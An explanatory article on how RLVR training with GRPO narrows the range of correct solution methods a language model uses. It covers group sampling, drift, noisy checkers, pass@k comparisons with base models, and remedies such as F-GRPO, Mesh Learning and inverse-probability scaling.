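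GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward, 0.625, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.484. This gives each correct attempt an advantage of +0.77 and each wrong one −1.29. Training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to their advantages.

If each method had its own parameter, as each arm did in the bandit problem, the parameter for the pairs method would rise by 4 × 0.77 / 8, or 0.39, times the learning rate. On the same scale, the parameter for the corner method would rise by 0.10, the one for the mistake would fall by 0.48, and the one for the build-up method would not change. With a learning rate of 1, which exaggerates the effect of a single step, the shares would change as follows.

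| | Before | Attempts in the group | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs method | 40% | 4 | 53.8% |
| Corner method | 20% | 1 | 20.1% |
| Build-up method | 10% | 0 | 9.1% |
| Mistake | 30% | 3 | 16.9% |

The chance of a correct answer rises from 70% to 83%. The build-up method still loses probability because no attempt in the group used it and the shares have to add up to 100%, so its share falls when another method's rises. It would be missing from 43% of groups of eight by chance.

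In practice, GRPO also uses clipping, which limits how far one update can move the probabilities. *Rate or Fate?* shows that clipping has no first-order effect on the average path when the steps are small. It matters more here that the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all pass or all fail, because every advantage is then zero.

### An objective with no preference

RLVR maximises the probability of a correct answer. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove that any policy that never makes a mistake is optimal, however it divides its attempts among the correct methods. The objective does not push training away from any such policy, so the final division depends on the path training took.

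The objective does not require the rarer methods to become less likely during training. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that no correct method loses probability when training uses infinitely many attempts per problem and a KL penalty, which preserves the ratios between equally good options. If training removed the mistake from the polygon problem in this way, the three methods would end with probabilities of 57%, 29% and 14%.

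All this assumes that the methods are equally reliable. The build-up method takes seven additions, so a model may make mistakes more often with it. If 95% of attempts with the pairs method pass but only 85% with the build-up method do, the pairs method has higher fitness, and ordinary selection removes the build-up method. Such differences in reliability probably cause some of the narrowing in real models, but they are absent from experiments with artificial outputs that are correct by definition.

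### How an early lead grows

Lochab and colleagues describe the loss of equally good methods as a cycle of four steps. A method with probability π appears Kπ times on average in a group of K attempts, so common methods appear more often. Every correct attempt has the same advantage, so a method with four attempts in the group gets four times the total update of a method with one. The more common method therefore gains probability, as the leading arm did in the bandit problem, and then appears even more often. Once a method's probability falls well below 1/K, most groups don't contain it, and it gets almost no updates of its own. For groups of eight, 1/K is 12.5%, so the build-up method is already at some risk of being lost at 10%.

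A very rare method can in principle recover, although Lochab and colleagues call the last step irreversible. It still appears in an occasional group, and each appearance raises its parameter as much as any other correct attempt would. But their language-model runs went through the training problems only twice, which gave a rare method few chances to recover.

They also argue that the ratio grows faster and faster, which is true only while the advantage of a correct attempt stays constant. With large groups and a perfect checker, that advantage is √(f/(1 − f)), where f is the share of attempts that fail, so it shrinks towards zero as the model improves.

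Dividing by the standard deviation still makes the collapse faster than it was for the simple bandit learner. It multiplies the whole average update on a problem by one factor, so the shares follow the same path at a different speed. The bandit learner took 10,000 units of time to reach a ratio of 38 to 1 between its two good arms. With normalised rewards and very large groups, reaching that ratio takes about 150 units. Small groups lose much of this speed because a group with no failures leaves the model unchanged. When 0.6% of attempts fail, 95% of groups of eight contain no failures.

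To watch the cycle, Lochab and colleagues built a policy with just 20 possible outputs, three of them correct, so that they could read every probability. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, five times from each of three starting points. When the correct outputs' probabilities started at a ratio of 4:2:1, the one that began as most probable dominated in all five runs, and the effective number of correct outputs fell to about 1.2. The same happened from 1.5:1.2:1, with an effective number of about 1.4. When the three started equal, one still came to dominate in every run. It was the first output in three runs and each of the others in one.

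The runs that started from a ratio of 1.5:1.2:1 are the most informative. The favourite started with 41% of the probability on correct outputs and won all five runs, which would happen only about 1% of the time if drift alone decided the winner. Being common must therefore have been an advantage in itself, and the winner was random only when no output started ahead.

### Feedback or drift

Theorists disagree about whether GRPO itself favours common methods. According to *Rate or Fate?*, the correct method that is most common at the start wins. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude that GRPO is neutral among correct solutions. In their account, the ratios between correct solutions would stay constant without sampling noise, which makes them drift until only one or a few solutions remain. They attribute winner-takes-all feedback only to STaR,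 a self-training method covered in a later section.

Both analyses give every correct solution the same fitness, but *Rate or Fate?* follows the ordinary gradient, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar follow the natural gradient. As with the two equally good bandit arms, the leading solution pulls further ahead under the ordinary gradient, while the ratio between correct solutions stays constant under the natural gradient. *Rate or Fate?* derives both equations, and gets the constant-ratio one when each update carries a KL penalty towards the policy just before that update, rather than the usual penalty towards the model before training.

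Actual training matches neither equation exactly. It takes ordinary gradient steps, usually rescaled by an optimiser, on billions of parameters that all methods share.

*Rate or Fate?* treats a whole method as one arm, while Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar track each solution text separately. Suppose the pairs method holds 60% of the probability, spread evenly over 100 wordings, and the corner method holds 40%, spread evenly over 10. If every wording had its own parameter, the ordinary gradient would favour the corner method, because each of its wordings has a probability of 4%, compared with 0.6% for each wording of the pairs method. The most common method has the advantage only if training on one of its wordings also makes its other wordings more likely.

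There is some evidence that training on one correct method crowds out the others. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) measures how much a small training step towards one solution raises or lowers the probability of another, using the dot product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. The paper applies this to correct solutions to MATH500 problems. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote the solutions, and another language model sorted them by method. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods, which had weak or negative effects on one another.

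Huang and colleagues also prove that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, will very probably train a model to put nearly all its probability on one strategy. One of the theorem's conditions is that the model keeps making some mistakes. The theorem defines a strategy by the gradient products, so it applies to methods in the everyday sense only to the extent that the two definitions agree.

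Drift is easier to estimate with a simplified rule that extends Cross's rule for the bandit learner from single choices to groups. The rule assumes that all attempts are correct and that after each group of G attempts, each method's share pᵢ moves a fraction h of the way towards its frequency in that group. The shares then stay the same on average. Variety can be measured as the chance that two random attempts use different methods, 1 − Σ pᵢ². Sampling noise adds h²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/G to the expected square of each share, so expected variety falls by a fraction h²/G per step. With h = 0.1 and G = 16, it halves in about 1,100 steps.

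Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar simulated a policy with 12 possible solutions, eight of them correct. With batches of 16, one solution took over after a median of about 4,700 steps. With batches of 64, none had taken over by step 5,000, when the runs ended. This fits the rule's prediction that quadrupling the batch size makes drift four times as slow. But the support is weak, because the update the paper describes for GRPO gives every correct solution the same boost whether or not it appeared in the batch, and such an update would cause no drift.

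The simplified rule differs from GRPO in important ways. It keeps drifting when every attempt passes, whereas GRPO stops, and it leaves out the push towards common methods. It also assumes more than a thousand steps on the same problem, whereas each problem came up twice in the language-model runs of Lochab and colleagues.

Drift is unlikely to eliminate a method in two visits to a problem. It could if the model's preference for a method were a general habit shared across all problems, but then every attempt in a training step would count towards one large sample, and larger samples weaken drift. Lochab and colleagues used 64 problems per step with eight attempts each, or 512 attempts. With h still at 0.1, variety would take about 35,000 steps to halve, and their runs lasted about 300. The value of h in a real run is unknown, and a larger h would speed up drift. Larger samples don't weaken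 the average push towards common methods, however, so in large training runs that push is the likelier cause of collapse, with chance mattering mostly between methods that start close together.

### From one problem to the others

Experiments suggest that a language model's preference for a method carries over between problems. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* introduces ModeBench, a set of tasks with many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph or writing a short program. Its checker determines whether an attempt is valid and which solution it found, so nobody has to judge whether two answers count as different.

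Researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model with three RLVR algorithms on five kinds of task and measured how often two correct answers to a held-out test problem differed. This variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python task, the model at first solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, a GRPO variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it did so for as few as 22. The collapse therefore doesn't depend on that division. Repeated sampling of the test problems can't explain it either, because the model never trained on them.

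Fan and colleagues attribute the spread to shared parameters. When two problems call for similar reasoning, an update that favours one method on the first problem also favours it on the second. A method that was missing from the first problem's group can then become less likely on both. In a small classification experiment, they trained a model only on Persian cats, and its accuracy on Siamese cats fell. It fell faster when the two classes were more strongly coupled and when the groups were larger.

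### Why medium-sized groups can do the most damage

A correct method can lose probability when it is missing from a group, and Fan and colleagues derive a condition under which it must. They multiply each correct attempt's advantage by the current probability of its method and add up the results, then do the same for the failures. If the correct attempts have the larger total, every missing method loses probability.

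In the polygon example, the correct attempts add up to 0.77 × (4 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2), or 1.39, and the failures to 1.29 × 3 × 0.3, or 1.16, so the build-up method lost probability. Suppose instead that the model makes the mistake in 60% of attempts, uses the pairs method in 20%, and uses the corner and build-up methods in 10% each. A group with two attempts by the pairs method, one by the corner method and five mistakes would raise the build-up method from 10% to 11.6%, because the mistake loses more probability than the sampled methods gain. A method missing from the group therefore tends to gain probability while the model is bad at a problem and lose it once the model is good at it.

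Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group changes the model without containing a given rare method. If the model succeeds with probability μ and uses the rare correct method with probability τ, the chance for a group of N attempts is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

The first term is the chance that the rare method is missing. The other two subtract the cases in which all attempts pass or all fail, since those groups provide no training signal. For the build-up method, with μ = 0.7 and τ = 0.1, the resulting chance is 36% with two attempts, 52% with four, 41% with eight and 3% with 32. The risk is greatest at intermediate group sizes because very small groups often provide no signal and large ones usually include the method. For a method with τ = 0.01, the risk peaks at 88% with ten attempts and is still 72% with 32.

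Plyusov and colleagues first simulated a policy with 128,000 actions, 10,000 of them correct. The correct actions best kept their probability when the groups of sampled actions were very small or very large. The researchers then trained Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics and averaged the results over six benchmarks.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
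| GRPO, groups of 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 38.6% | 70.3% |

A more direct measurement gave the same order. The researchers checked how much probability training had taken away from correct solutions that were unlikely to begin with. The loss was greatest with groups of eight and smallest with groups of two.

Three group sizes are too few to show which size is worst, and the worst size should vary with the model and the problems. Andre He, Daniel Fried and Sean Welleck reported in 2025 that training with groups of 32 improved pass@1 and reduced pass@k at large k, much as groups of eight did here. Larger groups did more harm in the cat experiment, which is another reason not to infer a general rule.

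F-GRPO, the method in the table's last row, multiplies every advantage in a group by (1 − success rate)^γ, with γ set to 0.5 or 1. At γ = 1, it would shrink the update from the polygon group, where five of eight attempts passed, to 37.5% of its size. Every attempt in the group gets the same factor, so rare methods are not directly favored. They benefit because F-GRPO weakens the updates from groups with many successes, where a method missing from the group usually loses probability, and gives harder problems a larger share of the training.

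F-GRPO with groups of eight attempts matched the pass@256 of ordinary GRPO with groups of 32, but its pass@1 was 0.6 points lower. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary GRPO gave a higher pass@256 (72.0%) but a lower pass@1 (37.2%), and it requires keeping a second copy of the model in memory. Lochab and colleagues instead give larger updates to rare correct answers, as discussed in a later section.

### When the checker makes mistakes

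Checkers are often wrong. Unit tests miss bugs, and a program that compares answers may reject a correct one because of its format. *Rate or Fate?* describes a checker by its true-positive rate, the share of correct attempts that it accepts, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. These are also the average rewards of correct and wrong attempts, so the difference in fitness between them is

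J = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The correct methods as a group gain probability when J is positive and lose it when J is negative. When J is zero, selection favors neither correct nor wrong methods. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 80% of wrong ones has a J of 0.1, so it should still improve the model, although slowly.

The sign of J also determines whether each group becomes more concentrated or more even. When J is positive, the most common correct method gains on the other correct ones, while the mistakes become more evenly distributed because the most common mistake receives the largest penalty. When J is negative, the correct methods even out as they disappear, and one mistake becomes dominant.

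To test the threshold, the researchers trained a three-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python problems with GRPO in groups of eight, and randomly flipped the checker's verdicts at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each time, and measured accuracy on 594 other problems. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of those 594 problems.

| J | Wrong programs accepted | Correct programs rejected | Accuracy after training |
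|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose in every setting with a positive J, barely changed at zero, and fell almost to nothing at −0.1, which clearly matches the predicted threshold. The theory also predicts that any positive J leads to the same final accuracy, and that noise affects only how quickly training reaches it. The runs were too short to test this, since their accuracies were still far apart when training stopped.

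Dividing by the standard deviation can explain why the two settings with J = 0.3 gave different results. On a problem that the model solves 13% of the time, a checker that rejects 70% of correct programs and accepts no wrong ones gives rare rewards, with a standard deviation of 0.19. A checker that accepts all correct programs and 70% of wrong ones gives rewards with a standard deviation of 0.44, so the same J produces a push less than half as strong as with the first checker. *Rate or Fate?* relates the difference in results to how fast errors disappear late in training, but its own formulas for that stage imply that they disappear faster with the checker that did worse.

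In this experiment, the checker's errors were equally likely for every correct program. A real checker may reject one correct method more often than others, for example because solutions that use that method often present the answer in an unusual format. The method then has lower fitness, and selection works against it even if its answers are always right.

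## What the lost methods cost

Losing a correct method can be harmless. In a word problem from the GSM8K benchmark, Henry sets out to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 too many, drops 5 and has 110 left. The task is to find how many he baked last year. In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) tested a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on this problem before and after RLVR. Before training, 10 of its 59 correct solutions worked backwards from 110. After training, none of its 64 attempts did, and 53 of them set up the same equation. Both versions find the answer, 50, so the backward method was redundant here. Its loss could only do harm on other problems or under other conditions.

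### Does the base model know more?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, looked for damage by drawing up to 1,024 answers per problem from open base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and from the same models after RLVR. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then moved ahead as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

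They also trained a seven-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it along the way on competition problems.

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

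After step 150, further training raised pass@1 on new problems by 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4 points. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not add new ones. Raising the trained model's temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's did not close the gap.

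With enough attempts, however, a model can also score by guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random picks would include the right one 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting a problem as solved only if at least a chosen fraction of the attempts succeed. Yue and colleagues had checked for guessing by reading the solutions to GSM8K problems that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had a sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Base models also overtook trained models on programming tasks, where a guess almost never passes every test. Guessing probably explains little of the result, although a skill that works once in a thousand attempts is of limited use.

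Another reply was that most RLVR runs stop too early. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia used a method called ProRL to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), they argued that prolonged training keeps the trained model ahead of the base model at large k. The gains were largest on tasks that the base model could hardly solve, such as logic puzzles.

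Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, re-examined models from both sides of the dispute. Scores at neighbouring values of k come from the same answers, so separate error bars at each k cannot establish that two curves cross. Yang required clear evidence, over the whole curve at once, that the trained model led at a small k and trailed at a larger one. Of nine public models tested under the usual length limits, only one met this standard, narrowly, and it no longer met it after a correction for the number of tests.

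The length limits distort the comparison because base models tend to write longer answers. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), one base model ran out of space in 31% of its answers, while its trained counterpart did so in 12%. For this pair, Yang found no crossing at 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000.

On 1,060 new competition problems, with 32,000 tokens, the results depended on the model. Two 1.5-billion-parameter models, including the one from ProRL, beat their base model by 8 and 11 points on the first attempt but trailed it by 2 points at 128 attempts. Two 7-billion-parameter models showed no clear loss. Yang also trained a small model with four versions of GRPO, and all four fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096. A version that learned by imitating worked solutions stayed ahead throughout.

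Training made most hard problems easier. The deficit came from the 2% to 3% of problems on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer, even though the base model had sometimes been right. For example, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After ProRL training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none, because a mistake had replaced every correct method.

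In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) attribute such losses to interference between problems. They tracked correct solutions written by the base model and found that updates on some problems increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to others. After about 300 steps, pass@256 had fallen below the base model's. Preferences for a method also spread between problems. Qwen2.5-Math, which at first often reasoned by writing code, came to reason in ordinary language instead.

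A falling pass@k can also hide real gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed problems that a seven-billion-parameter model had failed 256 times in a row. During RLVR the model began to solve some of them, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of other problems.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that standard RLVR cannot extend a model's range because an unsolved problem provides no correct solution to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues partly got around this by training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed and giving each failure a reward of −1, where GRPO would assign an advantage of zero. This made the model's usual mistakes less likely and raised pass@256 above the base model's on two benchmarks.

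The claim that RLVR adds nothing new therefore looks too strong, though it still has some support. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that, in arithmetic, RLVR changed what models wrote without reshaping how they represented errors internally. Some small models show a loss at large k, usually of a few percentage points, while others show no detectable loss.

### Entropy and further training

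Ganqu Cui and colleagues reported in 2025 that accuracy and entropy are closely linked during RLVR. Across many runs, accuracy R followed the formula

R = b − a exp(H)

where H is the average entropy of the model's choice of next token, and a and b are constants that they fitted to the data. Since exp(H) is the effective number of next tokens, accuracy rises as this number falls towards one. Accuracy can then rise no further than b − a. With a = 0.5 and b = 1.1, for example, reducing H from 0.5 to 0.1 raises accuracy from 28% to 55%, and removing the remaining entropy adds only 5 points.

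The formula does not show that losing correct methods limits a model, because entropy also falls when the model makes fewer mistakes or settles on one wording.

Aphale and Liu (*SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, 2026) tested whether low entropy makes a model harder to train further. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter coding model on worked solutions for between one and 5.8 passes through the data, then gave each version the same GRPO training. More fine-tuning raised pass@1 before GRPO from 15% to 19% and roughly halved the entropy, but it lowered the highest pass@10 reached during GRPO from 81% to 48%.

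Aphale and Liu attribute this to groups of attempts from which GRPO learns nothing because none succeeds. If a model solves 8.3% of its attempts, half of its groups of eight contain no success. In one run, the most heavily fine-tuned version fell to 2%, and at that rate 85% of groups contain none. Low entropy therefore did damage where success was already rare. A stronger coding model's success rate stayed far above this range, and the amount of fine-tuning hardly affected its GRPO result.

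### Sudden drops in accuracy

Huang and colleagues report a more dramatic failure, in which accuracy improves for a while and then drops abruptly. They saw these drops in models from the Qwen and Phi families and with five training recipes: GRPO, its variants DAPO and GSPO, and GRPO with either of two penalties for moving away from the starting model. They attribute the drops to the loss of strategies.

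They define a strategy using the gradient products from the previous section, which measure how much training on one solution raises the probability of another. Two solutions are neighbours if their product is positive and, for every other sampled solution, their products with it differ by at most 5% of the largest product in the sample. Solutions with exactly the same neighbours form one strategy. They compare whole sets of neighbours because A and B can be neighbours, and B and C, without A and C being neighbours.

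The explanation rests on two theorems. One is the result from the previous section that training concentrates a model on a single strategy, which also assumes a very small learning rate, long solutions and many problems. The other theorem sets a minimum for the total number of usable strategies, which must be at least proportional to

m N^(P − γ)

N is the number of test problems, P is the accuracy, and m is the smallest number of strategies the model starts with on any problem. γ limits how often an attempt at one problem gives the right answer to a different one. It has to be small, which rules out multiple-choice tests, where many problems share an answer. With 500 problems, four strategies per problem and γ close to zero, an accuracy of 80% requires a total proportional to 4 × 500^0.8, or about 577. At 70%, the figure is 310.

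Huang and colleagues conclude that training eventually leaves the model with too few strategies to maintain its accuracy, but the two theorems as stated are compatible. A strategy is defined for one problem at a time, so a model with a single strategy for each of N problems still has N strategies. For large N, that exceeds any fixed multiple of N^0.8. The theorems would conflict only if many problems came to share one strategy, and neither theorem shows that this happens.

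Huang and colleagues also propose a warning index that is cheap to compute during training:

MEI = ‖Σ vᵢ‖² / Σ ‖vᵢ‖²

For each attempt i in a group, vᵢ is the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the model's raw output scores. The index is 1 when the gradients are unrelated and 16 when sixteen attempts have identical gradients. The alarm threshold is 1.013, three standard deviations above the normal level for models before RLVR. This threshold is sensitive because sixteen gradients of equal length reach it when their average cosine similarity is below 0.001. In a GRPO run, the index crossed the threshold early and surged again before accuracy fell, so the first alarm is a poor guide to when accuracy will drop sharply.

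In the same paper's remedy, Mesh Learning, a stronger language model writes four hints for each problem before training, each naming a different method. The model in training then attempts the problem under each hint. A penalty keeps the methods growing at the same pace by comparing the average log-probability of each method's correct solutions with its value before training. If this average has risen by 2 for one method and not at all for another, the softmax formula converts the gains into shares of 88% and 12%, and the penalty pushes the first method down and the second up. This is negative frequency dependence measured from each method's starting probability, so, like a KL penalty, it does not by itself make an initially rare method common.

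With Mesh Learning, the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME, compared with 43.3% for the best of the five recipes. On 30 problems with four attempts each, that is 68 correct answers instead of 52. Qwen3-4B gained 2 to 5 points on three other mathematics and science tests, and an older seven-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 to 3.4 points. At 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-4B's lead on the 2026 AIME was 33 points. The hints alone brought little or no improvement, so the benefit must come from the penalty or from combining the two.

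### Did lost strategies cause the cliffs?

RLVR runs can crash for reasons unrelated to strategies. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Penghui Qi and colleagues, 2025) argues that rounding errors are often the cause. The software that generates answers and the software that computes updates round numbers differently, so the model learns from answers that a slightly different model generated. A number format with finer rounding made training more stable. The shortage of useful groups that Aphale and Liu describe could also keep accuracy low after something else has reduced it.

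Many models have few strategies and no cliff. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* measures variety by how often two correct answers differ. Unlike a count of distinct solutions, this rate does not rise just because more answers are correct. On the first three difficulty levels of the paper's benchmark, ModeBench, frontier models answered 99.1% of questions correctly, but two correct answers differed only 23% of the time. For a model with fewer than two billion parameters, which solved about a quarter of the problems, the rate was 57%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced 1,024 valid colourings for a set of graph problems but averaged only 1.16 different colourings in eight answers.

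Variety can also shrink during RLVR without a sudden drop in accuracy. In experiments by Yuan and colleagues, pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth and twentieth training epochs, while pass@1 rose from 37.3% to 37.7%.

Losing methods is therefore not enough to cause a cliff. Mesh Learning is the best evidence that the loss contributes, since accuracy stayed stable when the penalty kept the methods balanced. A penalty might stabilize a run for other reasons, but the two ordinary penalties Huang and colleagues tried did not prevent the cliffs. A cleaner test would start with models that differ only in their number of methods, use the same high-precision arithmetic for all, and check which fail first.

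### Methods that the model no longer starts

A method can disappear because the model can no longer carry it out, or because the model never starts it. Zhou and Li distinguished these cases using Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 can make 24 as 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 or as 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program can list every valid solution. Zhou and Li grouped the solutions by their first number and first operation, so these two both belong to the "4 ×" group.

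They trained a three-billion-parameter model with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. Between steps 50 and 275, pass@1 rose from 5% to 29%, while the share of valid solutions the model found in 320 attempts fell from 34% to 11%. Variety also fell by about half on the 58 puzzles the model solved at both steps, so the loss wasn't confined to puzzles it had stopped solving.

Zhou and Li then supplied only an opening, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and let the model finish. At step 275, this raised the rate of valid solutions with that opening from 1.8% to 21.2%. The same openings had led to a solution only 11.3% of the time at step 50, so the model had become better at finishing solutions that it hardly ever started. Even when Zhou and Li supplied 28 openings that had disappeared from 320 attempts, the model succeeded 53% of the time, about as often as at step 50.

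Token probabilities show the same pattern. In valid solutions written by a program, the average probability per token fell by a factor of about 90 for tokens before the first operation and only 1.3 for later tokens. Selection had acted almost entirely on the opening. The rest of the method survived because the model used the same arithmetic in the solutions it still wrote.

Countdown solutions are short, which leaves little room for mistakes after the opening. On ordinary mathematics problems, Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had dropped, and it reached a correct answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. Recovery was much harder on the few problems where Yang's models had settled on a wrong answer. The models still failed on most of these when given as many as 4,096 tokens of a correct solution.

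Prompting the model for a different method helped little. In the Countdown experiment, it raised the share of valid solutions found in 64 attempts from 11.1% to 12.5%. Huang and colleagues also probed their models with prompts, which may be why they found the lost strategies increasingly inaccessible. Blending part of the trained model's later layers with their weights from step 50 raised the share to 15.2%, with no loss of accuracy. Using the old model for half of the attempts raised it to 21.1% but reduced pass@1 by 12 points.

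Keeping the openings varied during training may take fewer resources. Kim and No find in *Where Rollouts Begin* that reasoning models strongly prefer certain first tokens, even though the choice has little to do with correctness. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* instead stores one correct example of each solution found during training and trains the model on all of them equally. This improved both accuracy and variety across three model sizes.

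### When variety is worth keeping

Extra methods are useful when a user can try several answers and recognise a good one, for example with unit tests or a proof checker. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) notes that further attempts add little if the correct answer is already the most likely one. Further attempts matter on problems that the model solves only occasionally, where a model with one method wastes them by repeating itself. More sampling may not fix this. On ModeBench's Python problems, which have several hundred valid outputs on average, GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four of these outputs in 512 attempts. Combining answers from two different models covered more solutions than either model did alone.

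Variety is also useful when the task changes. The model in the bandit section that learned to answer as Alice scored zero on questions that only Bob would answer. If a model can still use the old method but has stopped doing so, a few examples that begin with that method may be enough to bring it back, so the loss could be small. The loss is larger if the model has to rediscover the method by trial and error, as Aphale and Liu's overtrained models show.

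The third case, a flawed evaluator, is in one respect the most awkward, because the problem can't be detected from the score that guides training. Some flaws only make variety look worse than it is. Yuan and colleagues found that the base model's scores rose on every benchmark when they accepted a correct answer in any box in the response, rather than only in the usual place. Other flaws hide real errors. Suppose a program's tests miss a bug that method A produces on 10% of tasks. If every attempt uses A, the attempts all contain the same bug on those tasks, and their outputs agree. If some attempts use a method without the bug, the outputs differ on those tasks, so a programmer knows where to look.

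## Paying more for rare correct answers

Mesh Learning leaves an initially rare method rare, but a reward that rises with rarity can bring it up to an equal share.

Genetic algorithms have used rewards that favor rare solutions since the 1980s. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions and breeds each generation from the high scorers of the last. On a function with several peaks, the whole population usually ends up on one of them, even if the others are just as high. In 1987 David Goldberg and Jon Richardson proposed fitness sharing, which divides each solution's score by its niche count, roughly the number of solutions close to it. If 20 solutions are on a peak of height 1, each scores 0.05, and so does each of 10 solutions on a peak of height 0.5. The two groups then reproduce at the same rate, so the population stays on both peaks, in proportion to their heights.

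### Shares in proportion to reward

The replicator equation shows why this works. Suppose strategy i earns Rᵢ/pᵢ instead of Rᵢ. The average payment is then Σ pⱼ(Rⱼ/pⱼ), which is just the sum of the rewards, S, and the equation becomes

dpᵢ/dt = pᵢ(Rᵢ/pᵢ − S) = Rᵢ − pᵢS

A share grows while it is below Rᵢ/S and shrinks while it is above. Its distance from Rᵢ/S falls in proportion to exp(−St), so each share converges to Rᵢ/S wherever it starts.

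If four strategies earn rewards of 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, the rewards sum to 2.5 and the strategies' shares settle at 40%, 40%, 20% and 0%. The average reward, before dividing each reward by its strategy's share, is 0.9. Ordinary selection would reach 1, so keeping the third strategy lowers the average by 0.1. Without that strategy, the two best would get half each and the average would be 1.

The loss in average reward can be much larger when there are many mediocre strategies. If one strategy earns a reward of 1 and a hundred others earn 0.1 each, the best one gets only 9% of attempts and the average reward falls to 0.18. Allocating attempts in proportion to squared reward would raise these figures to 50% and 0.55.

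A checker that awards only 0 or 1 removes most of this problem, but not the part caused by differences in reliability. If the pairs method from the polygon problem passes 95% of the time and the build-up method 85%, their shares of the model's answers settle at 53% and 47%. The success rate is then 90.3%, compared with 95% for a model that always uses the pairs method.

### Dividing by frequency in the group

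*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* adds this idea to GRPO and calls the result IPS-GRPO, for inverse probability scaling. The model writes a group of attempts, the checker scores them, and the algorithm counts how often each outcome occurs in the group. It divides each reward by that frequency, or by a minimum ε if the frequency is lower, then makes an ordinary GRPO update.

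If a program could recognise the methods in the earlier group of eight attempts at the polygon problem (four by the pairs method, one by the corner method and three mistakes), each pairs attempt would get a reward of 1/0.5 = 2, the corner attempt 1/0.125 = 8, and each mistake 0. The group average would be 2, so each pairs attempt would have an advantage of 0, the corner attempt +2.45 and each mistake −0.82. With a learning rate of 1, as before, the shares would change as follows.

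| | Before | After GRPO | After IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs method | 40% | 53.8% | 40.3% |
| Corner method | 20% | 20.1% | 27.4% |
| Build-up method | 10% | 9.1% | 10.1% |
| Mistake | 30% | 16.9% | 22.3% |

The probabilities of the correct methods move closer together, and the build-up method no longer loses probability when it is absent from the attempts. But learning is slower in this step, with the chance of a correct answer rising to 78% instead of 83%. IPS-GRPO also keeps evening out the methods' probabilities when all eight attempts pass, whereas GRPO would stop.

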